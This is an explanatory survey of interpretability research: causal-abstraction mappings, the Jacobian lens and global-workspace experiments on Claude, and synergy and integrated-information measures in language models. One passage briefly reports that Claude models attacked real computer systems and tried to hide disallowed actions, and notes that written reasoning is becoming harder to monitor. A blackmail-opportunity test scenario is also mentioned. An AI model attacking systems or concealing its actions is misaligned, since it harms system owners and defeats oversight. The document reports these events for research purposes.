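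The theorem proves only that such a mapping exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. They trained a small three-layer network to judge whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. With rotations, the intermediate results were easy to find in the lower layers and much harder to find in the third, which would normally suggest that the network has finished using them by then. With a flexible nonlinear mapping, accuracy was almost perfect at every layer, and it was still over 80% on a network with random weights.

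They then tested Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters on the names task. The proposed algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. The nonlinear mapping reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but the most flexible mapping matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly from the start of training. In these cases, the mapping itself must be computing something that the researcher would credit to the network.

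One algorithm, which copied the first item and calculated the rest in one step, did not fit in practice. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every mapping. Sutter and colleagues think their nonlinear mapping was too small for it, so the theorem's guarantee can be hard to reach with a mapping of ordinary size.

#### Limiting the mapping

The most common reply is to allow only linear mappings. On the 410-million-parameter model, their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, as it should in a test of the model. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively persuasive but say they can't justify it formally. Linear mappings were also sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so even these mappings may learn part of the task.

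A linear mapping will miss variables that the network represents in other ways. Csordás and colleagues (2024), for example, found small recurrent networks that distinguished the positions in a sequence by the size of a vector instead of its direction. A linear test can fail because the network doesn't use the variable or because it represents the variable in a form the mapping can't capture.

Another reply is to require the mapping to work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their nonlinear mapping had low accuracy, which suggests that it had memorised facts about particular names. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) also argues that generalisation and prediction are central to whether a system really implements a computation.

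Generalisation alone doesn't show that the network is adding, though, because a flexible mapping could learn to add and give the right answers for new numbers whatever the network was doing. Researchers therefore need to limit the mapping's complexity as well as test it on new inputs. They can also compare its accuracy with the results for random weights or arbitrary labels, as they do with probes. Researchers haven't agreed on how complex a mapping may be, and Sutter and colleagues point out that research on probes never settled the same problem.

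### Why research priorities changed

A full decomposition of a model would supply the variables first, which would make it much easier to choose between algorithms. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey explained why full decomposition is no longer the main focus of Anthropic's interpretability team. The first reason was practical. Claude models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators needed to know what a model was representing when it acted and which parts of its context led to the action.

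The team also worries that models will become harder to monitor by reading what they write. Lindsey cites OpenAI's report that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that inspect activations could help, and they can work without a complete account of the network. The team is also studying models at other levels of description, so it hasn't abandoned basic research.

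Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly.

These decisions are about where research is most useful in the near future and don't prove that full decomposition is impossible. Cammarata, for example, has become more optimistic about understanding whole networks, and proposes having many AI agents study the networks' neurons and test explanations by experiment.

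## Broadcasting in the middle layers: the Jacobian lens and the workspace hypothesis

One way to inspect a model's activations without decomposing the whole network is to find which words they make the model more likely to say. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe a method for this that they developed at Anthropic and tested mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They conclude that the middle layers contain a small set of representations that many parts of the network can read. The model seems to rely on these when it reasons in several steps without writing the steps down.

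### The Jacobian lens

A small change to the residual stream at one token can alter the final vectors at that token and at later ones. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the average of these effects:

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{passages},\; i \leq j}{\mathrm{average}}\;\; \frac{\partial h_j^{L}}{\partial h_i^{\ell}}$$

Here $L$ is the last layer, $i$ is the token where the change happens, and $j$ is the same token or a later one. The average runs over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, similar to pretraining text. This gives one square matrix per layer, which the lens applies before the usual normalisation and unembedding:

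$$\mathrm{JLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LogitLens}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The output is a ranked list of tokens. If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, this would be the ordinary logit lens.

The averaging matters because the Jacobian for a single prompt also reflects what that prompt does with a representation. Suppose a small push along one direction changes three tokens' scores as follows:

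| Topic of the prompt | "France" | "Paris" | "French" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capital city | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| A language | +1 | 0 | +2 |
| A holiday | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| A football match | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Averaged over all four prompts, the direction mainly makes the model more likely to say "France", although in the first prompt alone it would seem to represent Paris.

The tuned lens learns to match the model's final output. On a question about the colour of Mars, it gave the answer "red" from layer 38 onwards, where Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100 as percentages of the model's depth. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". Of the three lenses, the J-lens was the worst at predicting the next token but the best at finding known intermediate steps, even when its average included only ten passages.

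Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reviewed the work at Anthropic's request. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he attributes most of the Jacobian lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to the fact that it accounts for later tokens. At "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model has already retrieved "basketball" but won't output it for several more tokens. The logit lens can miss this because it covers only the next token.

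### Why the J-space is not a subspace

The lens assigns a direction $v_i$ to every token in the vocabulary. There are more tokens than dimensions, and the directions usually span the entire residual stream, so the set of all their linear combinations would just be the stream itself. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of vectors that a few of these directions can produce with non-negative weights:

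$$\sum_{i \in S} c_i v_i, \qquad c_i \geq 0, \quad |S| \leq k$$

They usually set $k$ to 25 or less. For example, if $k$ is 1 and the directions are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, the J-space consists of only three rays from the origin, even though the directions span the plane. It is not a linear subspace, because a linear subspace contains the sum of any two of its members, and the sum of the first two directions, $(1, 1)$, lies outside the J-space.

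The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in this set, which the researchers approximate with a step-by-step search. A larger $k$ lets the component include more of the activation, so what counts as inside the J-space depends partly on the researchers' choice of $k$.

### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. It describes the brain as many specialised processors that work in parallel and largely separately. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the processors, including those that produce speech. The workspace holds very little at a time, so contents compete to enter. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) summarise the version they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux. In this version, neurons with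 long connections form the workspace, and information enters through "ignition", a sudden, self-amplifying rise in activity about a quarter of a second after a stimulus. They hold that being conscious of something is nothing more than this process. Gurnee and colleagues compare only the functions and take no position on whether language models have experiences.

### Reasoning steps in the J-space

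"The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the model to identify a spider without naming it. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5. To test whether the model used this, the researchers exchanged the spider and ant components of the activation. With the two directions as the columns of $V$, and $V^{+}$ as its pseudoinverse, the swap is

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

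where $\sigma$ exchanges the two numbers in $c$. Coordinates of 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant" become 1 and 5, and everything at right angles to the two directions stays the same. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept for a random one of the same kind changed the answer to match the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

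Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has worked out the number. This makes it less likely that the first swap works only because the spider direction contains some of the direction for "eight". The separation may be less clear in other models. On some of the prompts Nanda examined in Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps worked about equally well.

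If the J-space broadcasts its contents, the same swap should also work for many questions. Replacing France with China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the model gave the right answer for the new concept 76 times, and 101 times when the researchers doubled the swap's strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked but none of the 48 number swaps did. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that the lens doesn't find.

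#### Tasks that don't depend on it

Some tasks use the same information without depending on its J-space representation. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then said French when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so finding a word there doesn't show that the model is using it for the task.

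In another test, the model had to keep lines of text to a consistent width, which requires a running count of characters. No count appeared in the lens while the model was continuing the text. When the researchers asked for the width of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping those in the forties for ones in the sixties changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where the model broke its lines.

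The researchers also removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token across a range of layers, but kept any that matched the model's ten most likely next tokens. The strongest version of this intervention reduced accuracy on two-step questions from almost perfect to near zero. Most next-token predictions on ordinary text changed much less. On a set of 14 tasks, the model did almost as well as before on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage, but much worse on translation, summarising, analogies and trivia questions. The intervention reduced performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then stored the intermediate results.

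Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between flexible reasoning and automatic processing. The pattern also partly fits a simpler division, because the unaffected tasks mostly require the model to choose or copy an answer, while the affected ones require it to produce its own words. Keeping the most likely next tokens protects what the model is about to say, but not words it may be preparing for later.

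### Controls for circularity

The researchers chose the J-lens directions for their effect on the model's output, so these directions are guaranteed to have some link to its answers. To test whether the J-space has a special role, they derived representations of concepts by other means and split each into its J-space component and the remainder.

In the first test, the researchers asked the model to think of a member of a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They obtained a vector for each concept from the model's activations in response to a question about it. The J-space component accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. With both parts scaled to the same size, swapping the J-space component put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%.

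The second test is more informative about silent reasoning. For each unspoken intermediate concept, the researchers averaged the activations over prompts that implied it in different ways and subtracted the average for all concepts. They then repeated the swaps on 90 two-step questions:

| Part of the concept's representation that they swapped | Answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| J-space component (about 10% to 15% of the variance) | 61% |
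| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space contents held at their original values | 6% |

The first two rows are good evidence that the J-space matters for more than speech. Gurnee and colleagues take the third row to mean that the remainder works mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. However, holding the J-space contents in place also keeps the old concept there, which may counteract the swap and account for some of the fall from 28% to 6%.

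For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively higher layers of Opus 4.5. To check this without J-lens directions, the researchers changed each intermediate result using differences between average activations. Changing the 21 affected the answer around layer 71, and changing the 42 affected it around layer 79. These layers match where the lens had shown each number. Nanda considers this agreement strong evidence that the steps are real.

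### Which layers and how much content

The J-lens lists meaningful words from about layer 38 to layer 92. In this range, the same word often stays near the top of the list across several neighbouring tokens, as one would expect of a topic or an intermediate result. Above this range, the list quickly turns into a prediction of the next token. Using a different measure, a study of synergy between model components also found that the middle layers differ from the layers before and after them.

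The lower layers could appear empty because of a limitation of the method. The J-lens directions there occupy only a small part of the stream, so the lens can't distinguish much, whatever the layer contains. Fernando and Guitchounts found a similar narrowing when they multiplied Jacobians through many layers of open models. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lower layers may contain reportable information in a form the lens can't read.

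To estimate how much the J-space contains at once, the researchers rebuilt each activation from J-lens directions, adding one at a time until the next improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, they typically used about 25 directions. These explained at most 10% of the activation's variance beyond what random directions explained, so most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space.

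The 25 directions may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. After reading the single word "shark", the model also had "whale", "fish" and "ocean" in its J-space. When it read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at any point, counting all the middle layers together, and only one or two in a single layer. When it read a list of animals, nearly the whole category was present after a few items, including animals not yet listed. Once the list switched to colours, most of the animals disappeared within a few words.

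This limit applies to each token's vector separately, so the J-space at one token doesn't have to keep everything the model may need later.

### Broadcasting between layers and between tokens

#### Amplification by MLPs

For a direction $v$ of length one at layer $\ell$, the researchers measured how strongly the next MLP responds to it, compared with random directions $u$:

$$\mathrm{gain}(v) = \frac{\lVert \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell+1}(v) \rVert}{\mathrm{median}_u\, \lVert \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell+1}(u) \rVert}$$

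The gain of J-lens directions was near 1 in the lower layers, rose to about 10 in the middle layers, and fell again near the top. The directions in which individual MLP neurons write had a gain near 1 throughout.

Part of the tenfold gain probably comes from how the lens works. Each J-lens direction is an average gradient, the direction in which a small change raises a token's final score fastest. The next MLP helps determine that gradient, so the method tends to pick out directions that the MLP amplifies. The researchers also tested features from sparse autoencoders, whose training doesn't use gradients of the model's output. The features most concentrated on a few J-lens directions had the highest gain, and the least concentrated half had a gain near 1. This makes the finding more convincing, although the researchers still used the lens to rank the features.

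#### Heads that relay J-space content

To find heads that carry J-space content to later tokens, the researchers scored every head in the middle layers on how strongly its OV matrix amplifies J-lens directions and how well it keeps them distinct, so that "France" at one token arrives as "France" at another. They called the top 1% by both scores "broadcast heads".

The control experiment applied the same random rotation to all the J-lens directions, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them. The best heads for the rotated set scored much lower, so the result depends on the actual directions and not just on those lengths and angles. But attention also contributes to the average Jacobian, so the heads' weights could have influenced which directions the lens found.

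Removing the heads tests whether they matter in a running model. The comparison was with random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers:

| | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the lens's top 25 tokens that stay there, at the most affected middle layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Positions where the model's top prediction changes | 5% | 2% |
| Rate of reporting an injected concept, normally 0.54 | 0.09 | Slightly higher than normal |

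For the last row, the researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it. They then added a J-lens direction, such as the one for "lightning", to its activations at the user's message and asked what it noticed. To report the concept, the model has to carry it from the user's message to its reply, which is what the broadcast heads are supposed to do. This is the strongest of the three results, because it measures the model's behaviour and the random heads caused no loss. The first row measures the effect through the lens, and the second shows that ordinary predictions depend little on these heads.

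### Ambiguous inputs

Ignition should make the brain settle on one interpretation of an ambiguous stimulus. The researchers looked for a similar effect by mixing the embeddings of two countries within sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___":

$$e = (1 - \alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

They raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences, and measured how far the activation at each layer had moved from country B's activation to country A's. In the lower layers, it moved smoothly with $\alpha$. From about layer 38 onward, it stayed close to one country's activation until $\alpha$ reached a threshold, then switched sharply to the other's.

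They also chose mixtures that favoured neither country on average. In the lower layers, most individual activations lay about halfway between the two countries. By the middle of the network, most J-space components were close to one country or the other. The rest of the activation split the same way a little later.

The basic measurement doesn't use the J-lens, so it is independent evidence that something changes around layer 38. It is weaker evidence of ignition, because a mixture of two embeddings never occurs in normal use, and layers trained only on real tokens may move an unfamiliar vector towards the nearest familiar one without any competition for a workspace. The change also affects the rest of the activation, so it isn't specific to the J-space.

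### Comparison with the brain's workspace

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research but see several differences from the brain. They exchanged drafts with the Anthropic team in May and June 2026, and the team started some of the experiments to answer their questions.

**Ignition.** In the first draft of their commentary, they said that the work hadn't shown all-or-nothing entry into the J-space, and they suggested testing stimuli near a threshold. They accept that later tests with ambiguous inputs show a rapid move to one interpretation, but they still write that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated".

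If contents compete for the workspace, they should also interfere with each other. The researchers asked the model to copy a sentence while thinking about two things, and found some competition, depending on the task. Two simple concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, appeared at the same token about as often as chance would predict. A concept and the answer to an arithmetic problem did so only 9% of the time, compared with 29% by chance. The arithmetic answer ranked in the lens's top five in 95% of trials without the second task, but in 72% with it.

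Dehaene and Naccache thought 25 concepts were too many for a workspace, since most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. They suspected that many of the 25 were aspects of the same idea. The word lists support this, but it is still unclear whether the J-space has limits like those of a human workspace.

**Recurrence.** In the brain, loops between regions sustain the contents of the workspace, whereas information in a transformer's forward pass moves only from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. Gurnee and colleagues reply that a network without loops can reproduce as many steps of a recurrent network as it has layers. For longer reasoning, the model can write out intermediate results and read them back. Dehaene and Naccache agree that both points reduce the difference. But a model does nothing between inputs, so it has no counterpart to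 the brain's spontaneous activity at rest, which changes in sleep and under anaesthesia.

The researchers also ran a test based on a method from psychology. The prompt implied a country without naming it, for example by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and the model had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the J-lens direction for France between layers 38 and 54 hardly affected the model's ability to say "France" when that was the correct answer, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name another country. Removing the direction between layers 75 and 92 made "France" less likely in both cases. The earlier range therefore seems to help the model suppress an obvious answer, and the later range to prepare the word it will say.

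### Concepts without a token of their own

The J-lens has one direction for each token, so no single direction matches a concept that takes several tokens to write. When Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it an opportunity for blackmail, the lens showed only "black", leaving readers to guess the rest. Swaps often fail for such concepts for the same reason.

Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they averaged the model's activations just before the word would appear in short passages, then adjusted for how activations vary in general. This lens showed "blackmail" in full. Using it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven also changed the composer's nationality from Russian to German. Using the J-lens directions for the first parts of the names couldn't do this. The template lens worked about equally well for words of one to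 four tokens. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes showed the final answer too early, because it relies on correlations with what the model is about to say.

Both methods produce only a list of words. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear, but the list doesn't show whether or how the model has connected them.

### Replications on open models

Anthropic's models are closed, so outside researchers have to test the findings on other models. Anthropic released code for the method and, with the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, a demonstration on open models.

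Nanda replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B and is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results. He is less certain about the finer structural claims, which may have other explanations or may not hold in other models, and he takes no firm position on the comparison with a global workspace. He also expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there, so it would be better for suggesting hypotheses than confirming them.

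Smaller projects have had mixed results. *JLence* rebuilt the method from its description for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The Jacobians it calculated matched the measured effects of small changes to within about 1% to 2%. This confirms that the code computes the right matrix, but it doesn't show that these models have a workspace. *J-Space*, an explanatory article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

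*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a negative result on a much older and smaller model. This doesn't contradict the results from Claude, because such a model may do little multi-step reasoning for the lens to find. Gurnee and colleagues studied only large models and don't know whether small ones have a weaker workspace or none, so the result is also relevant to how general the workspace is.

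## Measuring integration: synergy between components and integrated information

Two approaches to measuring how far a system's parts combine information have confusingly similar names. Integrated information decomposition (ΦID) is a statistical method for analysing recordings of a system's activity. Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that assigns a quantity, written Φ and pronounced "phi", to physical systems. A language model can show a lot of synergy when analysed with ΦID and still have a Φ close to zero under IIT.

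### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

The mutual information $I(Y;X)$ is the number of bits that knowing $X$ gives about $Y$. With two sources, this total doesn't show whether they give the same information or different information. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, splits it into four parts:

$$I(Y;X_1,X_2) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Unq}_1 + \mathrm{Unq}_2 + \mathrm{Syn}$$

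Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. The simplest examples use fair coin flips:

| Sources and target | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources are copies of the target | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| One source is a copy, the other is unrelated | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| The target is 1 if the two sources differ (XOR) | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

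In the XOR case, knowing one source leaves the target at 50/50, but knowing both determines it. Losing either source therefore removes all information about the target, unlike when the sources are copies and either one is enough.

The information each source provides on its own is the sum of its redundant and unique parts, $I(Y;X_1) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Unq}_1$, and likewise for $X_2$. That makes three equations with four unknowns, so researchers have to define one of the parts separately. A common choice is to set redundancy to the smaller of $I(Y;X_1)$ and $I(Y;X_2)$. In *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026) instead define the unique information in $X_1$ as the lowest value of $I(Y;X_1 \mid X_2)$ across all joint distributions in which each source has the same relationship to the target as in the data.

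Both definitions give the values in the table, but they can disagree in other cases. Suppose the target is a pair of unrelated bits and each source holds one of them. The first definition gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, because each source provides the same amount of information. Halder and colleagues' definition gives 1 unique bit for each source and no redundancy or synergy, which seems more natural here.

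Riedl and Rosas (2026) note in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that some of the properties researchers want from a definition are incompatible with each other, so no definition is best for every purpose. The first definition is standard for Gaussian variables and gives an upper limit on redundancy in other cases. Overestimating redundancy raises the synergy estimate by the same amount.

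The decomposition has 4 parts for two sources, 18 for three and nearly 8 million for six, so studies of large systems usually analyse a few components at a time.

#### Adding time

ΦID extends the method to signals that change over time. It decomposes the information that two signals' current values give about both signals' next values:

$$I(X^1_t, X^2_t;\; X^1_{t+1}, X^2_{t+1})$$

At each step, the information can be redundant, unique to the first signal, unique to the second, or synergistic. Pairing the four possibilities at one step with the four at the next gives 16 combinations. The studies of language models use two of these, redundant at both steps and synergistic at both steps.

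For example, suppose two bits change at random at each step, except that whether they match never changes. Neither bit alone predicts anything about the next step, but together they predict whether they will match, which is 1 bit of persistent synergy. Two identical bits that never change have 1 bit of persistent redundancy.

### A synergistic core in the middle layers

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied ΦID to models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek families. They used 60 short prompts, with tasks from correcting grammar to writing a comforting dialogue, and had each model generate 100 tokens in response. At each token, they recorded the length of every attention head's weighted sum of value vectors:

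$$a(h,t) = \Big\lVert \sum_j A_{tj}\, v_j \Big\rVert$$

Each prompt gave a series of 100 numbers per attention head. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, the numbers came from the outputs of the MLP experts instead of the heads.

They then calculated the persistent synergy and redundancy for every pair of heads, and averaged each head's values over all the pairs that included it. They ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank to get each head's score. A head that is 250th from the bottom for synergy and 50th for redundancy has a score of 200.

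In all the models, the scores were highest in the middle layers and lowest in the early and late ones. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle region a synergistic core. In Pythia-1B, they found that the pattern was absent at the earliest training steps and developed gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

The comparison with the brain comes from a 2022 study by Luppi and colleagues, which found more synergy in brain regions involved in complex thought and more redundancy in sensory and motor regions. In both brains and language models, synergistic links formed a network where most components were only a few steps apart, while redundant links formed separate clusters.

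#### Removing and training the heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues switched off heads (or experts, in DeepSeek) from the most to the least synergistic and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved from the original model's. They used the original model's text throughout, so that early differences in wording couldn't build up. In four models, this order changed the predictions more than a random order did.

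In another test, they added random noise to the weights of a quarter of the heads and measured accuracy on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most with noise in the most synergistic heads and least with noise in the most redundant ones.

They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B while updating only the most synergistic half of its heads, the most redundant half or a random half. With reinforcement learning, over five runs of each version, training the synergistic half gave an average accuracy about 1.4 standard deviations higher than training the random half and 5.0 higher than training the redundant half. With supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, the three versions did not differ significantly.

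These effects are large relative to the variation between runs, but they don't show how much accuracy improved. If the standard deviation between runs were half a percentage point, a difference of 5.0 standard deviations would be 2.5 points. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning benefits from synergy because it promotes general skills, whereas supervised fine-tuning promotes memorisation. However, the two kinds of training also used different datasets, and the experiment covered only one small model.

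#### Whether synergy explains the results

These experiments are good evidence that the selected heads matter, but weaker evidence that they matter because of synergy, since they also tend to be in the middle layers. The random heads come from the whole network, so the comparison can't separate the effects of synergy and depth. Random heads from the same layers would have been a better control, like the one Gurnee and colleagues used for their broadcast heads. Still, the redundant heads mattered least even though many of them are in the early layers, which models usually depend on heavily.

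A more direct test would be to remove two heads separately and then together. If their synergy reflects how the model uses them, the joint effect should differ from the sum of the separate effects. A study of how a model assembles words from fragments found such a difference for three heads but didn't measure their synergy. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured synergy but didn't test pairs this way.

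ΦID scores are statistical and don't show that one head affects another. A head in layer 20 can affect a head in layer 5 at the next token only through the chosen token. Their activity may still be related over time because both respond to the same text. ΦID treats the two heads symmetrically, although the causal mask and the order of the layers make their possible effects on each other asymmetric.

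Reducing a head's output to its length also discards most of its content. The vectors $(3,4)$ and $(5,0)$ both have length 5, so a head could copy "Mary" at one token and "John" at another without changing the measured length. A head that attends to a sink has a very short output, so the lengths may partly reflect when each head is active. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that length is a simplification. Their analysis of heads also leaves out the MLPs.

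Analysing pairs misses any information that only three or more heads provide together. If a target depends on whether an odd number of three bits are 1, no two of the bits give any information about it, so every pair has zero synergy. The scores also only rank the heads by synergy and don't measure how much the model has in total.

### Preservation and composition

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, by Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), uses the same two quantities under the names "composition score" (persistent synergy) and "preservation score" (persistent redundancy). The recordings are also lengths of head outputs, but taken on school mathematics problems. The final score is the difference between the two quantities themselves rather than between their ranks.

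The main results, from Qwen3-8B, again show more composition in the middle layers and more preservation in the outer ones. Four other models had the same general pattern. These results support the earlier finding using different text, but they aren't an independent check of the measure. The recordings also came from only 10 problems.

When Zhang and colleagues measured MLP outputs alone, the layers changed gradually from preservation to composition, and the composition scores were highest towards the later middle layers. A clearer peak in the middle appeared when they combined the MLP and attention outputs. The shape of the synergistic core therefore depends partly on which components researchers include.

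Persistent synergy is information that two heads provide jointly at one token and still provide jointly at the next. The name "composition" suggests instead that a head combines information that was previously separate. Among the 16 parts of the decomposition, a change from unique to synergistic information would be closer to that meaning.

Other experiments in the study support the role of the middle layers without relying on these scores. Zhang and colleagues wrote sequences that follow the same pattern with different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They trained probes on one set of words to identify the pattern from what each layer added to the residual stream, then tested them on the other set. The probes were most accurate in the middle layers, where the identity of the current word was harder to recover. This suggests that these layers represent the pattern independently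 of the particular words.

They also removed heads from a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Accuracy fell most when they removed the heads with the highest composition scores first, and least when they started with those with the highest preservation scores. This test has the same problem as the earlier one, because the random heads did not come from the same layers. Zhang and colleagues say their results show that the components are important but not what algorithm they carry out, and they do not claim that models and brains are biologically equivalent.

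### Using synergy to test claims of emergence

People often call a model's ability "emergent" when they can't trace it to any one component. Riedl and Rosas argue that such claims need a test they could fail. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task.

One of their tests starts with a property $V$ of the whole system, and compares how well $V$ predicts its own future with how well the individual parts $X_k$ predict it:

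$$\Psi = I(V_t; V_{t+\ell}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+\ell})$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of steps ahead. In the example of two bits that stay equal or different, let $V$ be whether they match. The current value of $V$ perfectly predicts its future value, and neither bit alone helps predict it, so $\Psi$ is 1. For two identical bits that never change, with $V$ as their shared value, $\Psi$ is $1 - 2 = -1$, because the formula subtracts the same information twice. A positive result is therefore evidence of synergy, but synergy can still be present when the result is negative, since redundancy elsewhere in the system can outweigh it.

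The proposal makes some informal claims about language models easier to test. Riedl and Rosas conjecture, for example, that models trained to write out their reasoning will have less synergy within each forward pass, because they can store intermediate results in the text.

They accept that researchers must choose the components, the target, the time step and the definition of redundancy, and that each choice limits what a result means. They also say the synergistic core covers only pairs. But they call the core "causally necessary" for tasks that require integration, a stronger claim than the removal experiments can support without a control for depth. Rosas is also one of the researchers who reported the core, so their assessment isn't independent.

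### Φ and the cost of splitting a system

IIT is about what a physical system does to itself, not about the statistics of its outputs. Giulio Tononi first proposed it in 2004. The current version starts from six properties that its supporters consider true of every experience, including that each experience is a unified whole and exists for the one having it. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, summarise how the theory turns these properties into a calculation:

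1. Choose a set of physical units and note their current state.
2. Calculate how much this state reveals about the units' previous and next states, treating all states as equally likely beforehand.
3. Divide the set in every possible way and find the division that loses the least information, with suitable scaling. This loss is the system integrated information, $\varphi_s$.
4. Keep the set only if its $\varphi_s$ is higher than that of every set that overlaps with it.
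5. Combine the contributions of all the groups of units within the set. The total is Φ.

According to the theory, the sets that remain after step 4 are conscious, and Φ measures how conscious each one is. The calculation of Φ includes states that the system never enters in normal use, whereas ΦID uses only recorded activity.

#### Why a feedforward system scores zero

The divisions in step 3 can cut influence in one direction only. Suppose two units, A and B, copy each other at every step. Cutting A's influence on B loses information about B's next state, and cutting B's influence on A loses information about A's, so every division loses information.

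Now suppose A takes its state from outside and B copies A. Cutting the influence from B to A causes no loss, because B doesn't influence A. The smallest loss is therefore zero, and the two units don't form a whole.

The same argument applies to any system without loops. Its units can be ordered so that influence runs only forwards, which means cutting the backward direction loses nothing. If someone built one forward pass of a transformer as a circuit, with separate parts for every cell of the grid, the circuit's $\varphi_s$ would be zero, however many components it had.

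A few feedback connections can make Φ positive. *From cacophony to hierarchy*, by Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), reproduces two networks of six units each. One is mostly feedforward and has a Φ of 0.48, while the other has many loops and a Φ of 11,452. Φ is measured in "ibits", which differ from ordinary bits of information.

Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* that a feedforward system can reproduce any input–output function. So if IIT is right, no behavioural test can establish that a system is conscious. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) illustrates this with three small circuits that do the same counting task and go through equivalent sequences of states. Two have the same $\varphi_s$ but very different values of Φ, and the third has a $\varphi_s$ of zero because it splits into smaller systems.

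### Why the calculation applies to hardware

A diagram of a transformer shows which calculations depend on which others, but the units in IIT are physical parts. The chips that run a model use the same processors for many calculations and move numbers in and out of memory on a schedule, rather than having a separate device for each head or layer.

The argument that a feedforward circuit has zero integrated information doesn't apply directly to a language model on an ordinary computer, because computers contain physical feedback loops. IIT's supporters expect a low value for a different reason. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that a computer as a whole probably wouldn't form one causal entity, but would break up into many small parts, whatever program it ran.

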